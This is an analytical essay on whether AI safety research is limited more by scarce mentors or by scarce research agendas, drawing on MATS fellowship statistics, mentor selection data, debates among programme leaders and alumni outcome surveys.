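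Busier mentors, limited funding or a change in what MATS counts as a mentor could explain this. In 2026 many mentors belonged to a "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere share an application and supervise projects together. Each project has one main mentor, and some have co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. A co-mentor who joins a few meetings counts as much as a mentor who supervised four people in 2022. Hours of supervision would be a better denominator than the number of mentors, but fellowships don't usually publish those hours.

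The rise in applications between 2025 and 2026 is also doubtful. The acceptance rate for summer 2025 was 4.3% among everyone who completed the first stage and about 7% among those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, 4.3% implies roughly 2,280 people at the first stage, slightly more than the 2,203 who applied in 2026. A completed application in 2025 included questions from individual streams, but in 2026 MATS asked those questions only after it had cut the pool. The apparent jump from 1,454 to 2,210 may therefore come mostly from the new procedure. Among first-stage applicants, the acceptance rate rose slightly, from 4.3% to 5.4%.

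Other programmes are similarly selective. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, puts its acceptance rate at around 3% and the range for comparable programmes at 1–5%. Its summer 2026 cohort had about 25 fellows, which implies roughly 800 applicants at a 3% rate. SPAR took about 300 people in one batch in 2025, about three times as many as MATS, but its programme is remote, unpaid and open to part-timers. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 in a four-month programme where its researchers propose the projects, but its application page doesn't include the number of applicants.

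*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows across the field will finish programmes that year. It reports acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes, based on research its author had not yet published. MATS makes up a small part of the total, since it has moved to three cohorts a year, which would provide only 360 places even at 120 fellows each. The estimate also counts some people twice, because some fellows do more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellows from nine programmes, found that over 10% went on to another fellowship.

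Pivotal roughly guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had barely changed in about two years, because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal had gone from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. It thought the very best applicants had improved while the weakest successful applicant was about as good as before. MATS's figures partly contradict the guess about acceptance rates, since the share of completed applications MATS accepted fell from 15% in winter 2023–24 to under 7% in summer 2025. The first-stage figures for 2025 and 2026 fit the guess better.

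### Why applicant numbers are a poor guide

A steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the shortage is steady either, because people decide whether to apply partly based on their chances. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives applicants a calculator for this decision and argues that applying is often worthwhile at low odds. Suppose a place is worth £5,000 more to someone than what they would otherwise do, and applying takes time they value at £150. They should apply if they have more than a 3% chance of getting in. If the programme doubles its places, the odds improve and more people find it worth applying, until the acceptance rate drifts back towards 3% even though there are twice as many places.

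In the same example, halving the effort of applying lowers the break-even chance to 1.5%. The programme could then attract about twice as many applicants without any change in mentors, agendas or the number of capable people. Fellowships have made applying easier. MATS shortened its summer 2026 application so that most people could finish it in one to two hours. Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour, with another 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, and pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant.

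Applicants also reuse their answers. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) is one applicant's log of applying to several fellowships in the same season. The MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions from individual streams, and ended in rejection after a work test. yeedrag recommends putting effort into MATS's general questions because most other fellowships ask similar ones and the answers can be reused. If every programme's applicant pool overlapped with others in this way, adding up their applicants would greatly exaggerate the number of people trying to enter the field.

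Double counting happens within MATS too. The 1,059 people who listed streams in 2026 applied to about eight each on average, according to the ranges MATS gives. That makes nearly 9,000 applications, or 89 per mentor. A mentor who complains of being swamped may be looking at that number, although there were only 22 applicants per mentor.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Adding up applicants over several years therefore gives a much larger number than the number of people who applied. Streams ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the new ones. MATS attributes most of this gap to the early filters, but among empirical applicants who reached stream review, the rates were still 25.9% and 14.6%. The returning applicants may have improved since their rejection, or they may have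 been good enough the first time and lost a year. MATS can't yet tell, because it didn't record which cohort they had applied to or how far they had got.

Some people apply for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and computing worth up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows. The programme also leads to jobs at well-known AI companies. An offer like this would attract many applicants in any field, including one with plenty of mentors. A shortage of agendas and a shortage of mentors would also both lead to many rejections, so even a perfect count of capable applicants per mentor couldn't tell them apart.

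### Waitlists

Waitlists are better evidence because they identify particular people whom a mentor was willing to supervise. Of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026, 108 had accepted by the time of MATS's analysis. If the remaining 12 of the 120 places went to people on the waitlist, 51 acceptable applicants were left without a place. To take them as well, the 100 mentors would have needed to average 1.7 fellows instead of 1.2, which is what mentors averaged in summer 2025.

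MATS was therefore not short of capable juniors, at least by its own mentors' standards. Ratings from earlier cohorts support this: MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that mentors' average ratings of fellows were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026, even though the programme was growing. If MATS had been running out of good applicants, the ratings should have fallen. But they might have stayed up because new mentors had lower standards or valued different things. Some critics think the typical fellow now runs better experiments but understands less about why AI might be dangerous, and ratings from mentors who mainly want experiments would not show that decline in understanding.

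Like the number of people ranked, the length of a waitlist depends on how many reserves each stream chose, so it gives only a minimum for the number of capable people left out. The 519 people who received a work test or interview give a looser upper figure, since streams thought each was promising enough to spend time on. Subtracting the 126 who received offers leaves 393 people, some of whom did badly in the test or interview. The number of capable people MATS turned away is probably between 51, the length of the waitlist, and 393, plus an unknown number removed by the automated scoring.

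A waitlist still can't show why the stream had no room. The mentor may have run out of hours or projects, or MATS may have run out of money.

### Places that stay empty

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they could. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships it identified did so, despite having plenty of applicants. If a programme has a willing mentor, a budget and a project but leaves the place empty, adding mentors to that programme won't help. Most likely, it couldn't find enough applicants who met its requirements. The review suggests this explanation for the governance programmes, where some jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

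The claim rests on the same unpublished research as the acceptance rates, so outsiders can't check how many programmes had empty places or how many places were empty. Last-minute withdrawals could account for some of the empty places. Programmes may also use "capacity" to mean the most people their office can hold.

Scarce mentors can leave places empty too. Supervising a weak fellow takes a mentor's time and may produce nothing, so a busy mentor may prefer having no fellow to taking a doubtful one. In its report on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one because it considered mentor time its limiting constraint. In that case, the lack of strong candidates is again partly a result of scarce supervision.

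MATS can have a waitlist while other programmes have empty places because programmes select separately. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that Astra, a similar six-month fellowship, may have different criteria, so a person who suits one may not suit the other. Reviewers at programmes with thousands of applications also have very little time for each, and make mistakes. The paper proposes that programmes tell rejected applicants when they were good enough, share a database of strong candidates, and let applicants who narrowly missed a place at one programme skip the first round at another. This would cost much less than recruiting mentors. If programmes with empty places then accepted people from MATS's waitlist, that would show the problem was matching. If they turned those people down, they may want skills that MATS's applicants don't have.

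### What sets the number of places

MATS's report on winter 2023–24 identifies two limits on the number of fellows, funding and mentor time. Funding was the tighter limit that winter. The mentors MATS had chosen wanted more fellows than it could pay for, so its executives allocated places where they thought one more fellow would be most valuable, up to the maximum each mentor had set. MATS had also cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after many former fellows said they would have come for less. The saving paid for about 18 extra fellows, more than a quarter of the cohort of 63. In the model's terms, there were fewer funded places than supervised places, and the lower stipend raised the number of fellows without any new mentors or agendas.

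When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, however, 95% said it would slow progress on their own projects. A mentor's stated maximum therefore depends on how much they value their own research, how good the next applicant is and how much of the work a research manager can take over. Acceptance rates for individual mentors that winter ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so a mentor's popularity also mattered a great deal. Newcomers who wanted to work with a famous researcher faced a severe shortage, which adding an unknown mentor might not have relieved.

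In winter 2024–25, MATS expected to take 80 fellows, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 in total. A committee of twelve expert advisers scored the prospective mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least seven and took its diversity picks from those between five and seven, cut-offs it chose partly to arrive at 80 fellows. Some of the accepted mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS couldn't find enough replacements in time. It ended up with 77 fellows from 878 completed applications.

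So there was no shortage of people willing to supervise. There may have been a shortage of people MATS's advisers trusted to do it, but MATS says it wanted expert opinion on both mentoring ability and the quality of the research directions. A would-be mentor could have scored five because they supervise badly or because their agenda looked weak. If weak agendas were the usual reason, the shortage of good mentors was really a shortage of good agendas, but the published scores don't show which reason was more common.

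The cost of each place has risen since then. At the maximum rates for winter 2027, one technical fellow's stipend and computing cost $22,400 a month, up from $13,000 in autumn 2026. That comes to about $62,000 over twelve weeks, before housing, meals and travel. MATS's budget may have grown to match, but if it hasn't, spending more on each fellow's computing will leave money for fewer fellows. MATS also provides offices and housing, although it didn't name either as a limit in its winter 2023–24 report.

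The report also doesn't mention a lack of projects. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who mentored that winter, said the programme let him make progress on research ideas that he considered important but didn't have time for. We would expect to hear this if mentors were short of time, although researchers who have run out of ideas are presumably less likely to volunteer as mentors.

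## What happened as the number of mentors grew

Extra mentors on existing agendas should increase useful research if mentors are scarce, but lead to repetitive or shallow projects if agendas are. MATS has the most useful record for checking this, since it went from 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 to 100 in summer 2026. (The summary of MATS's report on the earlier cohort gives 20 mentors, but the report names 23.)

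### Four times the mentors, twice the fellows

Over the same period, the number of fellows rose from 63 to 120. At the earlier rate of 2.7 fellows per mentor, 100 mentors would have had about 274 fellows. The number of mentors grew by 77 and the number of fellows by 57, or about 0.7 extra fellows per extra mentor.

This is weaker evidence against a mentor shortage than it seems, because MATS largely decides how many fellows it wants before it chooses mentors. In such a programme, a new mentor mostly takes fellows who would otherwise have gone to another mentor, whether the field is short of mentors or research agendas. Each fellow may get more attention, but the programme doesn't take more fellows.

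Some of MATS's new mentors also weren't new to the field. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would have done otherwise, some said they would have mentored for a different programme. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running one such programme, the Astra fellowship, at the same time. But mentoring at MATS seems to have added some capacity elsewhere. On average, mentors thought the programme had improved their mentoring ability by 18%, and one now expected to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two.

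Research managers bring no research topic of their own, so their effect helps separate the two shortages better than that of new mentors. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor said that research management had saved them four productive hours over ten weeks. The median fellow got about two hours a week of their mentor's time, or 20 hours in all, so four hours would cover about a fifth of the time needed to mentor one more fellow. Most of the managers' help probably didn't replace mentors' time, since 57% of the mentors asked said they would probably not have spent that time with their fellows themselves.

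MATS couldn't have used even this small saving to add places that winter, because money was the tighter limit. It expected research managers to raise the number of fellows per mentor once it had more money, but that number has since fallen, perhaps partly because of co-mentoring.

### More people want to mentor than MATS can use

Kidd says that applications to mentor at MATS grow by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications to be a fellow by a factor of 1.8, while "deployed research talent" grows by a factor of only 1.25. At these rates, the number of fellow applicants per mentor applicant should fall by about 18% a year (1.8/2.2 ≈ 0.82). This might surprise people who think mentors are scarce. One reader of MATS's account of its mentor selection had assumed that senior researchers were too busy, and called it "wild" that 87 people had applied.

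The table compares the growth rates with the numbers for individual cohorts. The counts come from MATS's pages on summer 2022 and summer 2025 and its account of winter 2024–25. Kidd gives the acceptance rates for summer 2022 and winter 2026.

| Cohort | Would-be mentors | Mentors | Share accepted | Fellow applications per would-be mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 13 |
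| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 44% | 10 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 50% | 13 |
| Winter 2026 | about 190 | about 50 | 27% | about 7 |

Most of the last row is an estimate. Multiplying the 87 would-be mentors of winter 2024–25 by 2.2 gives 191 a year later, and 27% of 191 is 52 mentors. That is plausible, since MATS had 57 the summer before. The 100% for summer 2022 may only mean that MATS approached seven people it already wanted. Applications per would-be mentor fell from 10 to about 7 from one winter to the next, but summer 2025 goes against the trend, so a steady annual decline is only a rough description.

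The would-be mentors of winter 2024–25 wanted an average of 2.6 fellows each. To meet that demand, MATS would have had to accept about 25% of its applicants instead of 9%. For winter 2026, the estimated figure is about 38%. Streams in summer 2026 ranked only 9% of applicants. Ranked lists leave out some good people, but a programme that accepted every would-be mentor might well have run out of strong fellows before filling every place.

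Kidd's growth rates also suggest that a shortage of willing mentors isn't what limits the field. At those rates, the number of would-be mentors would grow about 11-fold over three years and the number of would-be fellows about 6-fold, but the number of working researchers would only about double. If the field lacked willing mentors, the number of working researchers should have grown much faster as more became available. Kidd concludes that the main constraints are training programmes and founders of new organisations. The figures would also fit a shortage of money, jobs, useful projects or good enough mentors.

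The gap between the growth rates is probably smaller than it looks. Kidd doesn't define "deployed research talent", but if he means everyone now working in the field, he is comparing a total with yearly flows. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers gains 200 people one year and 360 the next. The number joining has grown by a factor of 1.8, the same as applications, while the total has grown by only 20% and then 30%. A few years of data on how many people join the field each year would be more informative.

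Kidd would like the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, which is not much higher, but for hundredfold growth the number of researchers would have to grow about 78% a year, roughly as fast as fellowship applications do now.

### Why MATS turns mentors away

A limited budget explains part of the low acceptance rate for mentors, because the rate has to fall when more people apply for a similar number of places. A third more people applied to mentor in summer 2025 than in winter 2024–25, but the number of fellows also grew, from 77 to 98, and the acceptance rate rose slightly. MATS then found 100 mentors for summer 2026. Unless it lowered its standards, many people who were good enough to mentor must have been missing from the earlier cohorts.

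Some evidence also suggests that good mentors are scarcer than willing ones. In a MATS survey of its alumni, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Accepting a mentor applicant with either problem would increase the number of mentors but add little useful supervision.

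MATS's criteria, however, are mostly about research. For winter 2023–24, before it had an advisory committee, MATS judged potential mentors on six questions. It asked how much the person's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda, and whether the agenda might open up a new approach to the field. Another question covered research and mentoring experience together. MATS also asked what the person would do without its support and how supporting them would affect the wider field. The advisers' overall scores the following year don't separate research direction from mentoring ability either.

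MATS's figures by research area help to show what mattered in practice.

| Research area, winter 2024–25 | Would-be mentors | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

"Agency" covers cooperative AI and theoretical work on how ideal agents behave. Interpretability had the most would-be mentors and by far the lowest acceptance rate. This is probably because MATS had decided after winter 2023–24, when 37% of fellows' talks were on mechanistic interpretability, that it had too much work on the subject. It planned to shift towards evaluations, oversight and control. Interpretability researchers are unlikely to be much worse at supervising than other researchers, and the committee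 didn't lack sympathy for the subject, since half of its 12 advisers worked on it.

MATS had plenty of willing mentors in interpretability, so they were not the binding constraint there. It thought that another one would add less than a mentor in a different area. MATS had already said that a mentor's value depends on who else is working on similar or complementary agendas. In the model's terms, MATS acted as if interpretability had fewer useful places to spare than control did. This is a judgement by MATS and its advisers, and many interpretability researchers would presumably disagree.

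The figures for the other areas are harder to interpret. Governance and agency each had a 40% acceptance rate, and the difference between 6 and 8 acceptances out of 15 could easily be chance. Across all the areas, judgements about agendas seem to have influenced who was rejected at least as much as judgements about mentoring did, but settling this would require separate scores for each.

### Extra mentors on existing agendas

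Between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026, the number of mentors at MATS grew from 38 to 100, but the mix of empirical topics hardly changed. Among mentors in the three main empirical areas in winter 2024–25, 27% worked on interpretability, 31% on evaluations and 42% on oversight and control. In summer 2026, the corresponding shares of streams were 25%, 34% and 41%. These areas had 26 mentors in the earlier cohort and 32 streams in the later one, so many of the additional mentors probably shared streams with other mentors instead of starting their own.

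Growth like that could separate the two diagnoses, but the comparison mixes mentors with streams, and the 2026 count leaves out Nanda's stream and the streams outside empirical research. MATS has also changed its tracks repeatedly. It had five in winter 2024–25 and seven by autumn 2026, when MATS's *Autumn 2026* announced new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

Counts of researchers on each agenda across the whole field would be more useful than counts at one programme. In early 2024, MATS put the field at about 500 technical researchers, so one cohort of 60 could noticeably change the balance between agendas. If newcomers joined a few established agendas and the number of distinct agendas barely grew, agendas might be scarce, or those few might simply have room for everyone. To tell which, somebody would have to check whether the thirtieth person on an agenda does work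 as useful as the tenth person's.

At the start of the megastream's summer 2026 programme, according to MATS, dozens of researchers presented projects they wanted to see done. Fellows had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and some could propose their own. Whoever proposed a project normally became its main mentor, and some projects attracted more than one supervisor. Neither mentors nor projects look especially scarce in this part of the field, at least by the standards of the people proposing the projects.

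Other streams leave more of the research question to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor in autumn 2026 offers two half-hour meetings a week and "wide latitude" to choose a project, including ideas the mentor hasn't considered. By contrast, a team building cybersecurity benchmarks sets the direction and leaves the tactics to fellows. If agendas were scarce, fellows who choose their own project should struggle more to find something worth doing. Comparing the two kinds of stream would help test this, though fellows who want to choose their own project probably differ from those who don't.

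There are some signs that extra mentoring led to useful research. One winter 2023–24 mentor said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not otherwise have happened. Another credited an earlier MATS cohort with a line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Vanessa Kosoy, who also mentored that winter, said that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. The mentors chose these examples themselves. MATS found that far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would, and attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much of ten weeks.

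Citation counts suggest that at least some of the work is useful to other researchers. MATS reports more than 200 publications and 12,300 citations for its 527 alumni, or about 60 citations per publication. Individual papers vary widely. MATS lists 144 citations for a study of how small neural networks learn operations from group theory, and 18 for a study of anomalous tokens. The totals can't show whether quality fell as mentors were added, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Comparing each cohort's citations two years after publication would be more useful, but it would still miss a decline in quality if researchers on a crowded agenda were citing one another's minor results.

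### Whether the fellows improved

Kidd has said that MATS's standards have risen with every programme for four years. As evidence, he says that mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows go on to, and CodeSignal scores have all consistently improved.

The ratings don't support this very well. The averages stayed between 7.2 and 7.5, and a later MATS analysis found that the share of fellows rated as high quality stayed at roughly 25–35% from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The first attempt at reviewing some applications centrally, for winter 2026, made no visible difference. Ratings were similar in winter 2023–24, when mentors gave fellows averages of 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste and 7.0 for theory of change (an account of how their research would reduce the danger). The mean of those is 7.1, although MATS may have calculated the later averages differently.

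Kidd may have had a longer period in mind, since he was comparing recent programmes with 2022. Mentors may also have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would keep the ratings level. But the CodeSignal scores are weak support for his claim, since they don't predict mentors' ratings, and the same analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Whether fellows get jobs depends on what employers want as well as on how good the fellows are.

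Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed strongly with Kidd. MATS has used Lightcone's Berkeley campus. Habryka said it was obvious to him that the quality of the median participant had fallen over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a programme. He considered them worse contributors to the field than people in the early cohorts, though they might be better machine-learning researchers.

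Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to MATS's success at placing iterators. Habryka replied that his explanation predicted a falling acceptance rate, because as MATS becomes a route to prestigious, well-paid jobs, more people learn to look like good applicants and selection gets harder. He guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill, which MATS had become good at finding.

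Kidd largely accepted the guess. He said that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he sees this as "a feature, not a bug". He also said that the share of strong connectors, who create new agendas, seemed to have fallen, although their number had generally grown with the programme. He expects mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge more again as AI systems take over some of the iterators' work.

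Kidd and Habryka both think MATS has moved from theoretical towards empirical work, and from people who think about strategy towards people who run experiments. They disagree about whether this has been good for the field. Kidd's position makes most sense if existing agendas are worth expanding, because then the field mainly needs people to carry them out. Habryka thinks strategic understanding is scarcer. He argued that large organisations have the money, so they create demand for what he called "line-working talent", even if the field needs people who can decide what to work on.

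Other evidence about fellows' motives is mixed. MATS reported that mentors in winter 2023–24 rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows at 6 or above. A 5 described someone who was partly motivated by the risk but might switch if it became too inconvenient. Habryka was mainly criticising later cohorts. A participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts thought his claim was "somewhat true", but that most fellows were very concerned about existential risk. The participant remembered more very impressive people in the earlier cohort, and more very incompetent ones.

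Another commenter suggested that the change happened because the early cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom have now applied. In that case, fellows in larger cohorts would know less about the subject even if MATS's selection were excellent and the field had plenty of mentors and agendas.

### Shallow projects and theoretical mentors

A shortage of agendas should show up in the research. One researcher who has mentored at MATS looked at the posters at a recent cohort's final event. He thought a large majority of the projects were fairly "shallow" investigations, and few even seemed to be heading towards deep scientific work. He acknowledged that he had looked only quickly and that deep work is hard to finish in three months.

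Agenda scarcity predicts this, but the mentor's explanation was that fellows' careers benefit most from legible results, even when their mentors would like them to spend the time thinking. By comparison, he said, he spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and, he believes, helped him think more deeply afterwards. For his latest MATS cohort, he chose people who seemed happy to work that way.

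His account would explain why fellows do shallow work even in a field with many deep agendas. A fellow who has ten weeks to produce a poster and must then apply for extension funding has good reason to choose a small experiment over an open-ended question. If he is right, changing what MATS rewards might help more than finding new agendas. If his patient fellows still settle on shallow projects, a lack of good questions becomes a more likely explanation, although one small group would be weak evidence.

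A related complaint is about which mentors MATS keeps. A technical alignment researcher wrote that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who focused on real problems and replaced them with people working on easy but useless ones. He soon added that his comment was aggressive and offered little argument, and later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he still thought most of the field was working on the wrong things and that deferring to a committee didn't excuse MATS from judging research for itself.

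Kidd replied that the complaint referred to two mentors, and the critic agreed. Kidd said both did important research but already had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research programme. One seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a junior researcher. Kidd called the decision tough and said it was informed by the selection committee and feedback from past fellows. He had also offered to help both mentors hire. On his account, MATS didn't reject their agendas as worthless, and at least one decision depended partly on how the mentor would have used a fellow.

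MATS still supports some theoretical work. In winter 2024–25, 6 of its 38 mentors and 10 of its 77 fellows worked on agency. In summer 2026, MATS offered a stream on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems, and another at the Alignment Research Center, which seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. The claim that nearly all the serious mentors have gone depends on a narrow view of which work is serious. The departure of the two mentors would be a real loss of agendas only if their agendas are much better than what replaced them, and the committee and the critic disagree about whether they are.

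### What mentors' ratings can't measure

A mentor rates how well a fellow did on a project that the mentor usually proposed or helped to shape, and hardly anyone spends ten weeks supervising research they think is pointless. If two fields had equally good fellows, but every agenda was worth pursuing in one and half the agendas led nowhere in the other, mentors in both would give much the same ratings as long as nobody yet knew which agendas those were. We therefore can't tell from an average of 7.3 which of the two fields AI safety resembles. Habryka similarly said that many MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field.

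The more detailed ratings don't solve this. MATS found that a single factor, in effect the mentor's overall impression, explained 60–70% of the variation in its four scores, so a mentor who thinks highly of a fellow's experiments will probably also give a high mark for theory of change.

People outside the stream are in a better position to judge whether a project was worth doing. In winter 2023–24, MATS had ten of its alumni grade every fellow's research plan out of 100. The median fellow got 15 of the 20 points for the account of the danger and 32 of the 40 for the theory of change. MATS's later analysis found that mentors' ratings were only weakly related to reviews that appear to be of these plans, and that the relationship had weakened over successive cohorts. Mentors and outside reviewers may be judging different things, and alumni probably share many of the programme's assumptions.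 Still, the growing gap between mentors' and reviewers' ratings is a reason not to rely on mentors' ratings to judge whether more mentors have produced more useful research.

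## Comparing juniors who had mentors with juniors who did not

Most MATS alumni stay in AI safety, and many publish research. People who think mentors are scarce can cite this as evidence of what mentoring achieves, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the alumni would have done without a mentor.

The ideal comparison would follow one junior through the same year twice, once with an experienced researcher supervising the work and once with no supervisor. The agenda, money and colleagues would be the same both times, so any difference in useful research would be the effect of the mentor. Since this is impossible, a real study has to compare groups of mentored and unmentored juniors who are otherwise alike on average.

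AI safety programmes have published nothing close to a comparison of juniors who had mentors with juniors who did not. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published results for a comparison group of any kind, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The available figures describe different people and were collected in different ways.

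### What people with mentors went on to do

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

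MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This percentage presumably covers only people who had published, which would make it about 38 people, or just over half of those who replied. It also combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks there was a one in five chance of never writing the paper can honestly choose "possibly". Only 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the publication much better.

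MATS has since reported that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a similar share for 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Christopher Clay, who wrote it, calls the figure directional because he produced it quickly and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He also found people through LinkedIn, where people who have left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship. About 30 of the 647 worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

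Other programmes report similar figures. Thomas-Walters found claims of 90% for LASR Labs in its recruitment posts and 70% (58 of 83 alumni) for the Talos Fellowship in a donation appeal. These percentages mean little without a baseline. A share of 80% would be impressive if only 20% of similar people without mentors stayed in the field, but not if 75% did.

MATS also tracks its alumni's publications, a measure that doesn't depend on self-reports. The table uses the counts in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* and separates fellows who left after the main programme from those who continued into an extension phase.

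| Programme | Left after the main programme | Share who published | Continued into the extension | Share who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 54% | 25 | 76% |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 62% | 33 | 94% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 70% | 46 | 80% |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 48% | 75 | 63% |
| All four | 116 | 59% | 179 | 75% |

MATS fellows who stayed longer published more in every cohort. This is the closest the published data comes to comparing less mentoring with more, but it is a poor test. Fellows have to earn an extension, so those who continue were probably doing better already, and they also get more months of funded research time. MATS also describes the data inconsistently. It says the tracker has 584 entries, but its table covers only 382 people, including 87 from winter 2026 who had had little time to publish.

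### What people with little or no mentoring went on to do

The Long-Term Future Fund has paid many people to do independent research, so its grantees are a natural group to compare. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) used brief web searches to grade 23 grants about two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
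| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Of the 23 grants, 11 met or beat expectations, which is 48% of all the grants, or 65% of those with enough information to grade. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants.

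We can learn little from these figures about juniors without mentors. The grants Sempere graded also paid for Robert Miles's YouTube videos on AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. He kept most of the individual grades private, so outsiders can't pick out the researchers' grades. He also graded each project against what he had expected of it, so a modest project could score higher than an ambitious one that achieved more.

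Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better, so a fair comparison would have to match people on experience. When he followed up some of the grantees who had no visible results, he found that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Mentors usually push juniors to write up their work for others, so counting publications makes unmentored juniors look less productive than they are, although research that nobody can find is also less useful.

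AI Safety Camp provides lighter mentoring than MATS. It puts participants into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. For Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin looked up 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin's best guess was that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. Arb Research disclosed that the camp commissioned the assessment and that Arb's directors had been participants.

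The camp's 8% and MATS's 78% aren't comparable, because Arb counted people who changed careers, while MATS asked whether a particular publication would have existed. By Arb's measure MATS might score close to zero, because it mostly admits people who already have some research output and so can't publish for the first time. The two programmes also admit very different people. One commenter on Arb's assessment recalled that the camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018.

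ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches machine-learning skills for safety research, gives its participants teachers and classmates but no long-term research mentor. When its autumn 2024 programme ended, ARENA reported that four of the 33 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety and another 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to. At the end of a later programme, it reported that four people had confirmed offers and 23 were applying or planning to. At the end of another, it reported that four were in recruitment processes and 24 more were applying or planning to. ARENA made all three counts as the programmes ended, so they don't show what participants went on to do.

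Hackathons run by Apart Research would also be a useful comparison, since teams try to finish a small project in a few days with very little supervision. Clay's dataset includes 52 people from Apart's longer fellowship but doesn't follow hackathon participants. Thomas-Walters found no comparison group for 17 programmes, including Apart.

In a reply to Arb's assessment, Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, and that "independent research is worse for them". He gave no data, but the claim is plausible, and one alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". However, a lonely researcher might need colleagues more than a supervisor.

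Kidd also thinks that without programmes like MATS, people would apply for a grant, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would find a mentor this way, so even a group of independent researchers includes people with some mentoring. People also move between the groups. Another commenter on Arb's assessment had started at AI Safety Camp, then attended MATS and its extension, and had since spent about a year on independent research. That person could count as lightly mentored, mentored or unmentored, depending on when they were classified.

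### How strong selection is

Programmes choose people they expect to do well, so some of their alumni's success would have happened anyway. Thomas-Walters notes that in the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have got into alignment research on their own, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the programme.

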